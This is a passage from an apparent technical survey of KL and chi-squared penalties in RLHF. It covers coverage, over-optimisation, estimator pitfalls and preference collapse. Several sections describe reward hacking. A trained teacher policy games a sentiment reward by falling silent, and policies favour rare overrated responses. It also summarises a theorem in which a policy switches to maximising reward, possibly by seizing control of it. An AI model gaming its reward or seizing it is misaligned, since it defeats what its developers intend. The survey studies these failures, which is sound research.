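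A developer can also remove heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, as researchers often do when training agents on Atari games. Clipping discards important information when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the range. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. The optimal policy then reweights responses by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential. Under this constraint, the proxy reward stays finite at any fixed budget if its tails are sub-Weibull. This class includes some heavy-tailed rewards but not power laws like the one in the table above.

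### Responses the reward model has rarely seen

Even a bounded, light-tailed reward model can be badly wrong about responses that rarely appear in its training data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third only once. In that one comparison, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the third response a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, its best-fitting reward is infinitely far above that of the first, because widening any finite gap makes the recorded choice more probable.

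With that fitted reward, the Gibbs policy always gives the third response, at any β. In practice, training stops while the reward gap is still finite, but the exponential in the Gibbs policy magnifies that gap. At β = 0.1, each extra point of reward gap multiplies the third response's probability relative to the first by about 22,000.

A larger dataset is not enough if some comparisons stay rare. For every dataset size above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-response problem in which the fitted reward has at least a 9% chance of predicting new comparisons arbitrarily badly. Their method alternates between updating the reward model on the labels and moving the labels towards the model's predictions. The model still learns the right preferences for pairs compared many times, while a pair compared only once has little influence on it.

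The general issue is coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the responses that the trained policy will give. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with the coefficient

C = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over responses y drawn from π.

The reference policy has C = 1, and a policy that always gives a response of reference probability q has C = 1/q. Since the reward model learns from the reference policy's responses, its accuracy there is known. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most

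√(C × mean squared error on the reference policy's responses).

If the typical error on reference responses is 0.1 points, the limit is 0.14 points at C = 2 and about 15 points at C = 22,000.

C is always at least exp(KL), but it can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference. If a policy gives that response 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference, its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but C is about 100,000. This happens because a response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the average that defines the KL divergence, but as 1,000 in the average that defines C.

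### Chi-squared penalties

C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, apart from a factor of one half that some papers include. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise chi-squared divergence, keeping a KL term as well so that every response retains some probability. The combined penalty leads to a simple change in DPO. Where DPO uses β log(π/π_ref) as the implicit reward, their method, χPO, uses

β [π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)],

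and clips the difference between the two responses' values. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no response more than roughly 1 + 1/β times as likely as under the reference, up to a constant factor. At β = 0.1 that is about 11 times, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

They illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, and a worthless response takes up the rest. The developer knows that one of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. When n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then favour the wrong one. In that case, the exact optimum under each penalty works out as follows:

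| β | KL: share of the overrated response | KL: mean gold reward | Combined: share of the overrated response | Combined: mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.37 | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.145 | 3.0% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |

The reference policy averages 0.25, and always giving the decent response would earn 0.5. The combined penalty gets close to 0.5 over a tenfold range of β, whereas the KL penalty does well only near β = 0.145. At a third of that value, the KL-penalised policy is almost always wrong.

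Huang and colleagues present this as an example where no β serves DPO well. Their calculation for these four responses covers only β up to 1/(2 log n), or 0.072, and the table shows that a β twice as large works well. They rule out larger values with a more elaborate construction. The simple example supports the weaker claim that the KL penalty needs a much more precise choice of β.

Their main theorem bounds how far χPO's gold reward can fall below that of any other policy. The shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is calculated for that other policy. If the data cover a good policy well, χPO will do nearly as well as that policy, even if the data cover others badly. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training might have produced. The theorem assumes that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the model can represent the optimal policy,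 and the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The result also requires a well-chosen β. The ideal β depends on C, which is unknown, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from data.

They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o judging the results against a baseline:

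| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting, the difference between the two methods is within the noise. The large differences come from settings that are bad for DPO. The same β also does not give equally strong penalties, because χPO adds the chi-squared term to the KL term. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates a poor choice of β, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

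### Correlated proxies

Chi-squared divergence also appears in a bound that makes no reference to training data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's behaviour. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with less gold reward than the reference. For any policy, they prove that

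gold gain/σ_g ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where χ² is C − 1 and σ_g and σ_r are the standard deviations under the reference policy.

To see why, we can measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means. The proxy is then ρ times the gold reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the gold reward and has variance 1 − ρ². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, a policy can gain at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²) from the remainder. Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the gold reward.

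The bound also suggests a penalty of σ_r√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of χ². This is one of the few cases where theory supplies a coefficient, though calculating it requires knowing ρ, the proxy reward's correlation with the gold reward.

If proxy scores are Gaussian and the policy follows the Gibbs path, the bound guarantees an improvement only up to a divergence of 0.28 nats when ρ = 0.5, 1.4 nats when ρ = 0.9, and about 2.2 nats when ρ = 0.97. These limits are far too pessimistic for jointly Gaussian rewards, where the gold reward keeps rising as the divergence grows. But a bound that uses only the correlation must also hold in worse cases. In the earlier example with rare fabrications, the correlation was also 0.97, yet the gold reward was far below its starting level at a divergence of 2.6 nats.

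Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gridworld and RLHF. In the RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the gold score. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each, the KL penalty reached 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. The two penalties differ by less than KL runs with different random seeds do, so the experiment shows that using some penalty matters far more than which one is used.

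What the penalty compares mattered more in the other settings. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. In the insulin simulator, doses slightly smaller than the reference policy's can look close to them but lead to very different blood glucose levels over time. Penalising differences in actions alone left patients no better off than under the reference policy, with a score of −73.4 against −72.6. A chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together gave a better score of −47.6. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

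Lambert reports that the KL penalty was still the most popular regulariser in RLHF implementations as of 2026, and that other regularisers have tended to disappear by the next model in the same line of research.

### The case for KL from sample complexity

Other theoretical work is more favourable to the KL penalty. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) study how many labelled samples are needed to get within ε of the best achievable score. The number generally grows as 1/ε² without a penalty, but they prove that with one it grows only as 1/(βε) when ε is small, and that no algorithm can do better in general. Reducing the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

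The faster rate follows from the shape of the penalised objective. As noted earlier, training on r instead of g lowers that objective by β KL(π_r‖π_g). When the error r − g is small, this loss is approximately the variance of the error divided by 2β. With enough samples n, the error shrinks as 1/√n, so its variance and the loss shrink as 1/n.

The score in this result is gold reward minus β times the KL divergence, and the benchmark is the Gibbs policy for the gold reward at the same β. The theorem therefore describes how quickly a learner approaches that policy, not how good the policy is. A developer who wants to get within ε of the highest possible gold reward generally has to shrink β along with ε, so 1/(βε) again grows as 1/ε².

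The result also assumes good coverage. Zhao and colleagues define a coverage coefficient D² as the largest possible ratio of the squared difference between two candidate rewards on any single response to the average squared difference over the reference policy's responses. Their algorithm collects a number of samples proportional to D²/β² from the reference policy, trains an intermediate policy, and gathers further labels on that policy's responses. In the four-response example with n = 1,000, D² is 1,000, so the first stage alone would need far more than 1,000 samples at β = 0.05. The theorem is consistent with the counterexample because it requires enough data to include the rare responses. The theorem also assumes that rewards have a known maximum B and that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. With comparisons instead of ratings, the sample sizes include a factor of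 e^B, which is about 150 for B = 5.

Collecting labels on an intermediate policy's responses is not always possible. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study learning from a fixed dataset. They obtain the 1/ε rate when the data cover the optimal policy, using an algorithm that lowers each estimated reward to allow for uncertainty. They also prove that dependence on coverage is unavoidable with a KL penalty but disappears for a class of stronger penalties that includes chi-squared. This comparison again uses each penalty's own objective, so it does not show that a chi-squared penalty gives a higher gold reward.

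### When the reference is only a prediction

A language model trained on human text predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a prediction without staying close to what people would actually do. This challenges the assumption, made so far, that it is safe to stay near the reference policy.

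Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because it has not seen enough data to rule it out. The model's prediction is excellent, since the KL divergence from people to model is only 0.001 nats. Yet a policy that does it every time has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the model and an infinite divergence from people. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the policy's divergence from people can be unbounded even when people and the policy each have a small divergence from the model.

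Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that imitates people well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximising reward. The two programs fit all past data equally well, so if the switch takes k extra bits to write, the predictor gives the longer program at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the shorter one. Once the event occurs, a policy can follow the reward-maximising program with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 0.69k nats.

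This KL divergence is the total over the policy's entire future, and it does not grow with the length of that future because only the switch adds to it. It is low when the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data helps because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but it helps extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The danger also depends on the premise that near-maximal reward is itself bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward.

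Cohen and colleagues tested a milder version with a real language model. The policy played a teacher talking to a student simulated by Mixtral, an open model that also served as the reference. The reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Instead of a KL penalty, they built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once the silence had begun, Mixtral predicted that it would continue, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% of comparisons with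 the 10-nat policy.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the reference model. They also found that longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower. A small KL per token can therefore be misleading when the text is long.

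The experiment's reward was easy to exploit. Silence was a simple behaviour, but its simplicity did not come from its being optimal, as it does in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues say that neither the model nor the training was strong enough to test the theory directly. They did confirm that a predictive model can be pushed into a simple, inhuman pattern with only a small KL divergence, because it predicts that patterns will continue.

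They do not conclude that KL is the wrong divergence. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from doing anything to which the reference gives zero probability. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any event, would be worse, because the optimal policy would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference were perfectly trustworthy.

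Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true human policy is among the plausible models, the cautious reference never gives an action more probability than the human policy does. A policy within 10 nats of the reference is then also within 10 nats of the human policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to approximate it with a handful of models where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all of them might miss the same possibility.

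## Whether training reaches the Gibbs policy

The formulas for the Gibbs path describe real models only if training gets close to the Gibbs policy. The penalty sweep by Gao and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it does, since runs with the same KL divergence had different proxy rewards.

### A test for the optimum

At the Gibbs policy, the adjusted reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

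is the same for every response to a prompt. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, build a training method on this condition, but it also works as a test of any trained model. It needs only a response's reward and its probability under two models. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the reference policy has adjusted rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B. The 90/10 policy has 0.706 and 0.805, and the Gibbs policy has 0.717 for both. A's value is the lower one under the 90/10 policy because that policy has gone slightly past the optimum.

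The spread of adjusted rewards also gives the distance from the optimum. When exp(R/β) is averaged over the policy's own responses, the policy's probabilities cancel and leave Z. The average of R is the penalised objective itself. Therefore

β log E[exp(R/β)] − E[R] = β log Z − E[R] = β KL(π‖π*),

which is the shortfall from the loss identity. Anyone with samples from the policy can estimate the left-hand side.

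If two responses to the same prompt have different adjusted rewards, the policy is not at the optimum. Equal values in a small sample are much weaker evidence that the policy is at the optimum. For example, five responses sampled from the 90/10 policy are all A 59% of the time, and the estimated shortfall is then zero. Zhang and Zhang show that finite samples underestimate the shortfall on average. The error can be large when rare responses make up much of Z, and over-optimisation often depends on such responses.

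### Equal shifts in log-odds

With pass/fail rewards, the same condition implies that the log-odds of passing rise by 1/β on every prompt. Bhatnagar tested this on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it that other researchers had trained with a small KL penalty. Those researchers took their reward from an object detector that checks whether an image matches its prompt. Bhatnagar generated 32 images with each model for each of 398 new prompts, and counted an image as correct if two other automatic judges both passed it.

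Training raised the log-odds of a correct image by 1.80 on average, which multiplies the odds by about six. The rise varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation. Prompts on which the original model did badly tended to gain more. Applying the same 1.80 shift to every prompt predicts that 61.5% of the trained model's images would be correct, but 68.0% were. When Bhatnagar simulated a model that follows the law exactly, the same method predicted 1.7 points too little, so most of the 6.5-point error comes from a real departure from the law.

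Prompts with similar initial success rates could improve by very different amounts. Success rose from 14% to 73% on prompts that specified colours and a position, but only from 10% to 16% on prompts that asked for exact numbers of two kinds of object.

These results rule out an equal shift for this model but are only indirect evidence about RLHF. The model was trained on a graded score, while the judges gave pass/fail verdicts, and a Gibbs policy for the score need not shift the log-odds of a pass equally. Bhatnagar also notes that training stopped before the optimum and that the KL penalty applied to each step of image generation instead of to the finished image.

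That last difference matters because an image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Training cannot change how the starting noise is drawn, so it can only raise the odds of success separately for each starting noise. Suppose β is 0.5 and the original model succeeds half the time on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, every starting noise has a 50% chance of leading to success, and the optimum raises the success rate to 88%. On the second, half of the starting noises always lead to success and the other half never do, so the success rate stays at 50%. Even a perfectly trained image generator could therefore show unequal shifts. A language model does not have this problem, because all its random choices are tokens that the policy controls.

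Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, comes closer to a test on language models. His subject is GRPO, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards for the same prompt. For a pass/fail reward, this makes the difference between passing and failing 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current pass rate. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the pass rate settles down, it does so where

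log-odds of p = log-odds of q + 1/(β√(p(1 − p))),

with q the reference policy's pass rate. (GRPO also adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.) The shift is at least 2/β, and it is much larger when p is close to 0 or 1.

GRPO therefore has a different optimum from ordinary RLHF at the same β. At β = 1, the ordinary Gibbs policy raises pass rates from 10% to 23% and from 90% to 96%. Mroueh's recursion for GRPO raises the same starting rates to 45% and almost exactly 100%. If training shifted the log-odds of passing equally across prompts, that would be evidence that GRPO had not reached its optimum.

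Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with β = 0.1. He estimated the success rate on each of 1,319 test questions from 50 samples. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates moved closer to their predicted values during training, but the average error levelled off above zero, which he attributes to computational and statistical errors. Questions that the reference model never solved barely changed, as predicted.

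This is a weak test of the formula's exact form. At β = 0.1 the predicted shift is at least 20, so any question that the reference model solved once in 50 attempts should end up with a success rate indistinguishable from 100%. Many other formulas would predict the same. The experiment shows that training moved in the right direction but stopped short of the prediction. It cannot distinguish a shift of 20 from one of 10. Bhatnagar also fitted GRPO's formula to the image model, where the formula did worse than a single shift, predicting that 49.9% of images would be correct.

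### Predicting one coefficient from another

If one trained model is at the Gibbs policy for β, its probabilities also determine the Gibbs policy for every other coefficient. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use the relation

π at β/λ ∝ π_ref × (π at β / π_ref)^λ.

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference policy, setting it to 1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 2 gives the optimal policy for half the KL coefficient. The reward does not appear in the formula because the ratio between the two models already contains it.

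The relation is exact for whole responses, but sampling from the resulting distribution would require summing over all of them. Liu and colleagues instead mix the two models one token at a time, adding λ times the trained model's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. This approximation leaves out how each token changes the value of what may follow. The method also doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, but it lets a developer try many coefficients after training only one model.

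They checked the method by retraining models at the other coefficients. In a simple test, a small summarising model received a reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for all others. The mixed and retrained models had similar rewards and similar distributions of length. In a more realistic test, they trained a model at β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward. They then used mixing to predict how models with β between 0.2 and 0.01 would behave, and had PaLM 2, a large Google model, compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, and in both cases a penalty weaker than 0.1 did better.

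This agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that the models had reached the Gibbs policy. If every run stopped with log-ratios half as large as the Gibbs formula requires, mixing would still predict the retrained models perfectly, because halving every log-ratio has the same effect as doubling every β. The adjusted-reward test would detect this error. Two models can also have similar win rates while writing quite different summaries.

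Extrapolation worked less well in two other examples. A 7-billion-parameter chat model, trained with DPO at β = 0.1, refused to help make a fake credit card at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused but ran words together. A version of PaLM 2 that rewrote lists of arguments as prose invented fewer claims at λ = 2 than near the reference policy, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. These failures could come from the token-by-token approximation, incomplete training or over-optimisation, and the examples are not enough to tell which.

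### Sampling from the Gibbs policy without training

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approach the Gibbs policy for a single prompt without changing the model. Their method, QAlign, starts with a response from the reference policy, picks a random position in it, and has the reference model rewrite everything from there on. It accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp([r_new − r_old]/β) × old length/new length),

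and otherwise keeps the old one. The length factor corrects for the fact that longer responses have more positions to choose from. At β = 0.5, a new version of the same length that scores half a point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance.

Repeating this step many times produces responses whose frequencies approach the Gibbs probabilities. Z cancels because each decision compares only two responses. QAlign doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it could work with a model available only through an API. The drawback is that it needs many samples, because each new version keeps the start of the previous one and the responses change slowly.

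Faria and Smith tested QAlign on Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with the reward model from the same project and β = 0.5. They generated 1,024 responses per question on five benchmarks covering maths, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n with the reward model | 53.5% |
| Majority vote, reference policy | 62.3% |
| Reward-weighted vote, reference policy | 59.2% |
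| Majority vote, DPO-trained model | 65.6% |
| QAlign, with a majority vote | 67.1% |

With more computation, best-of-n began to worsen while QAlign kept improving. Most of the difference between the two in the table comes from voting. QAlign chose the most common answer among its samples or, on open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others, whereas best-of-n relied on a single high-scoring response. Comparing QAlign with ordinary majority voting better measures the effect of sampling from the Gibbs policy, and QAlign's gain there is 4.8 points.

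The reward-weighted vote weights samples from the reference policy by exp(r/β), so it has the same target as QAlign, and the two would agree with unlimited samples. Their 7.9-point difference at 1,024 samples shows how much the result can depend on the method used to approximate the Gibbs policy.

The Gibbs policy could still over-optimise the proxy, even though QAlign improved steadily. A larger n makes best-of-n optimise the proxy more strongly, but more QAlign steps only bring it closer to the optimum for a fixed β. A smaller β would move that optimum further along the Gibbs path, where quality may fall. Faria and Smith chose β so that QAlign accepted about half of its new versions on 128 maths problems, and kept it for every benchmark. The comparison with DPO measures accuracy on benchmarks, not adjusted rewards, so it doesn't show how far the DPO model was from its own optimum.

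### Why training may stop elsewhere

A policy learns about rewards only from the responses it samples. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy answers it correctly 99.6% of the time. But if training samples responses in groups of 16, as in Mroueh's runs, 85% of the groups contain no correct answer. All the responses in such a group have the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them about how to answer the question.

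Limited exploration can also reduce over-optimisation. The Gibbs policy may put most of its probability on an overrated response that the reference produces once in a billion attempts, but a training run may never sample that response. A partly trained model can therefore be better than the Gibbs policy for a flawed reward. This protection is unreliable, because a longer run may find the response, or a more common one with the same flaw.

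The clipping in PPO and GRPO also slows the policy's change. If clipping limited the growth of a response's probability to 20% per round, the 22,000-fold increase that the Gibbs formula allows at β = 0.1 would take 55 rounds. In principle, clipping affects the speed of training more than the final policy, but most runs end after a fixed number of steps and may stop before reaching the Gibbs policy. When β is small, the objective is also nearly flat around its maximum, so the last steps toward the Gibbs policy improve it little.

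The reference model may also change during training. Zhang and Zhang regularly replace it with the latest model, which in theory divides the effective β by the number of rounds. In their experiments, this schedule averaged 46.58% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 32.96% with a fixed reference. The result doesn't show whether the fixed-reference run had reached its own optimum.

### When the code applies a different penalty

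Some training code does not apply the penalty that its developers intended. Two common estimates of the KL divergence, for a response or token y drawn from the policy, are

K1 = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

K3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Both average to the true KL divergence, but K3 usually varies less between samples, so many developers prefer it. An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. When code puts the estimate in the training loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in value.

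For K1, that part of the gradient averages to zero. The code then adds noise but no penalty, however large β is. For K3, with a single choice of response, it is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), in which the two policies have swapped places. This penalty also pulls the policy towards the reference, but its optimum is different:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

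In the two-response example at β = 0.5, the swapped penalty puts 81% on A, compared with the Gibbs policy's 88%. At β = 0.1 it still gives B 4.8%, about a thousand times the Gibbs probability, so it preserves poor responses much better. It also protects much less against rare, overrated responses, because it has no counterpart to the exp(1/β) cap on how much more likely a response can become. If one response scores a point above all the others and has a reference probability of one in a million, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 gives it about 2%, while the optimum under the swapped penalty gives it about 90%.

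Tang and Munos confirmed the difference on small problems where they could calculate the exact optimum. With the correct gradient, the policy moved towards the Gibbs policy and ended closer to it when each update used more samples. With K3 in the loss, the policy converged to the optimum for the swapped penalty.

In a language model, an early token affects the divergence of all later tokens, but code that differentiates a separate penalty for each token ignores this effect. With K3, the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, so the swapped optimum is only a rough guide to the policy that such training reaches. Tang and Munos list TRL, the library that Mroueh used for GRPO, among the projects that these errors might affect.

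A simple remedy is to subtract K1 from the reward and treat it as a fixed number when updating the policy. On fresh samples from the current policy, this gives the correct gradient on average. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems:

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training |
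|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | the intended KL penalty | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | incorrect | partial or complete collapse at every β tested |
| K3 in the loss | swapped penalty, token by token | stable |

The collapse with K3 in the reward probably happens because K3 penalises tokens that have become rarer than under the reference. If a token has become ten times less likely, K1 is −2.3, so subtracting it raises the reward and helps restore the token's probability. K3 is 6.7, so subtracting it lowers the reward and makes the token rarer still.

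Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain in accuracy was 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These tasks have checkable answers, so the gains do not measure distance from the Gibbs policy or over-optimisation of a learned reward.

Large training runs often save time by generating responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, and none of the four combinations then has the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised such runs, including some that were unstable without a penalty. A penalty can therefore be useful even when its β no longer corresponds to the temperature of any Gibbs policy.

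## How preference rewards differ from the rewards maximum-entropy RL assumes

Maximum-entropy RL assumes that the reward is already specified. The designer of a delivery robot might subtract one point for each metre it travels and choose a temperature in the same units. Levine points out that the temperature adds no generality, because dividing every reward by it gives an equivalent problem with a temperature of 1. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's choices, so its scale depends on how consistently they chose.

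### What a point of reward means

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Substituting this gap into the Gibbs policy gives

odds of y₁ against y₂ under π* = odds under π_ref × (odds that labellers prefer y₁)^(1/β).

Suppose two groups of labellers compare the same pair of answers. The hurried group picks the better answer 75% of the time and the careful group 90% of the time. The odds are 3 and 9, so the fitted reward gaps are 1.10 and 2.20 points, with the careful group's gap exactly double the hurried group's.

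If the reference policy is equally likely to choose either answer and β = 0.5, the hurried labels give odds of 3² = 9, so the Gibbs policy chooses the better answer 90% of the time. The careful labels give odds of 9² = 81, or 98.8%. Keeping the hurried labels and halving β to 0.25 gives the same result, since 3⁴ is also 81. Stronger optimisation may be reasonable when the labels are clearer, but here it happened without the developer changing β.

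Without label noise, the preference labels don't determine the scale of the reward. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the response with the higher gold score always won, so for any pair that the proxy reward model can tell apart, a wider gap between the scores always fits the label better. The spread of the scores therefore depends on when training stops and on how confidently the proxy can predict the winner. A larger proxy that predicts the same labels more confidently will have wider gaps, and a policy trained against it at the same β will move further from the reference policy.

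Overtraining can widen the reward gaps even when the labels are noisy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the full distribution of comparisons recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, provided that labellers follow the formula. With limited data, a reward model that sees the same choices many times can start to treat a three-in-four preference as nearly certain. If extra training doubled every gap without changing the ranking, the model's accuracy on new comparisons would stay the same, but β = 0.1 would act like β = 0.05.

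A developer could detect this by checking calibration, for example whether labellers choose the favoured response 90% of the time when the reward model predicts 90%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β can correct for an overfitted reward model, because the policy depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. If the scores are twice as far apart as they should be, doubling β restores the intended scale.

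Normalising the rewards also changes the effective penalty. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2, rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 and training at β = 0.1 gives the same policy as training on the original scores at β = 0.2. Normalisation makes β easier to carry over from one reward model to another, but it removes the information about label noise contained in the scale of the scores, so the hurried and careful labels in the example above would lead to identical scores.

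GRPO normalises rewards separately for each prompt, which discards even more information. Suppose half of the responses sampled for a prompt receive one reward and the other half receive a higher one. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two rewards always differ by 2, whether labellers prefer the better responses 52% of the time or 95%. A near tie therefore influences the policy as much as a clear preference does.

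### When raters disagree

A 60/40 split between two answers can mean that every labeller is unsure, or that 60% of people firmly prefer one answer and 40% firmly prefer the other. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap of 0.41 in both cases. If the split reflects differences in taste, one might want the model to give each answer about as often as people prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. A policy matches preferences if it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which is the probability that labellers following an extended Bradley–Terry formula would pick it out of all the possible responses. They asked which term R(π), added to the reward of each response, has this policy as its optimum. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. Under preference matching, r equals log π plus a constant. The derivative of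 πR(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms add only constants to the average, so only an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 remains. Maximum-entropy RL at any other temperature, or with a KL penalty to a non-uniform reference, gives a different policy.

Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, the only possible answers are coffee and tea, and 60% of labellers prefer coffee. The optimal policies are:

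| Regulariser | Coffee under the reference | Coffee under the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, weight 1 | any share | 60% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 50% | 60% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 80% | 85.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 20% | 27.3% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50% | 98.3% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 80% | 99.6% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 20% | 93.5% |

At β = 1, the reference policy's bias carries over into the optimised policy and can even make the minority's answer the more likely one. At β = 0.1, the optimised policy gives the majority's answer nearly every time. A coefficient of 0.23 would produce a 60/40 split from the reference that says coffee 20% of the time. No positive β can do so from the reference that says it 80% of the time, because the penalised optimum can only raise the share of the preferred answer. Better data would not help, since the reward model in this example is already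 perfect.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case where the reference model strongly favours one answer and the trained policy almost never produces the other. As evidence that this can happen, they sampled pairs of responses from two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. These models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this imbalance, since each extra token lowers a response's probability.

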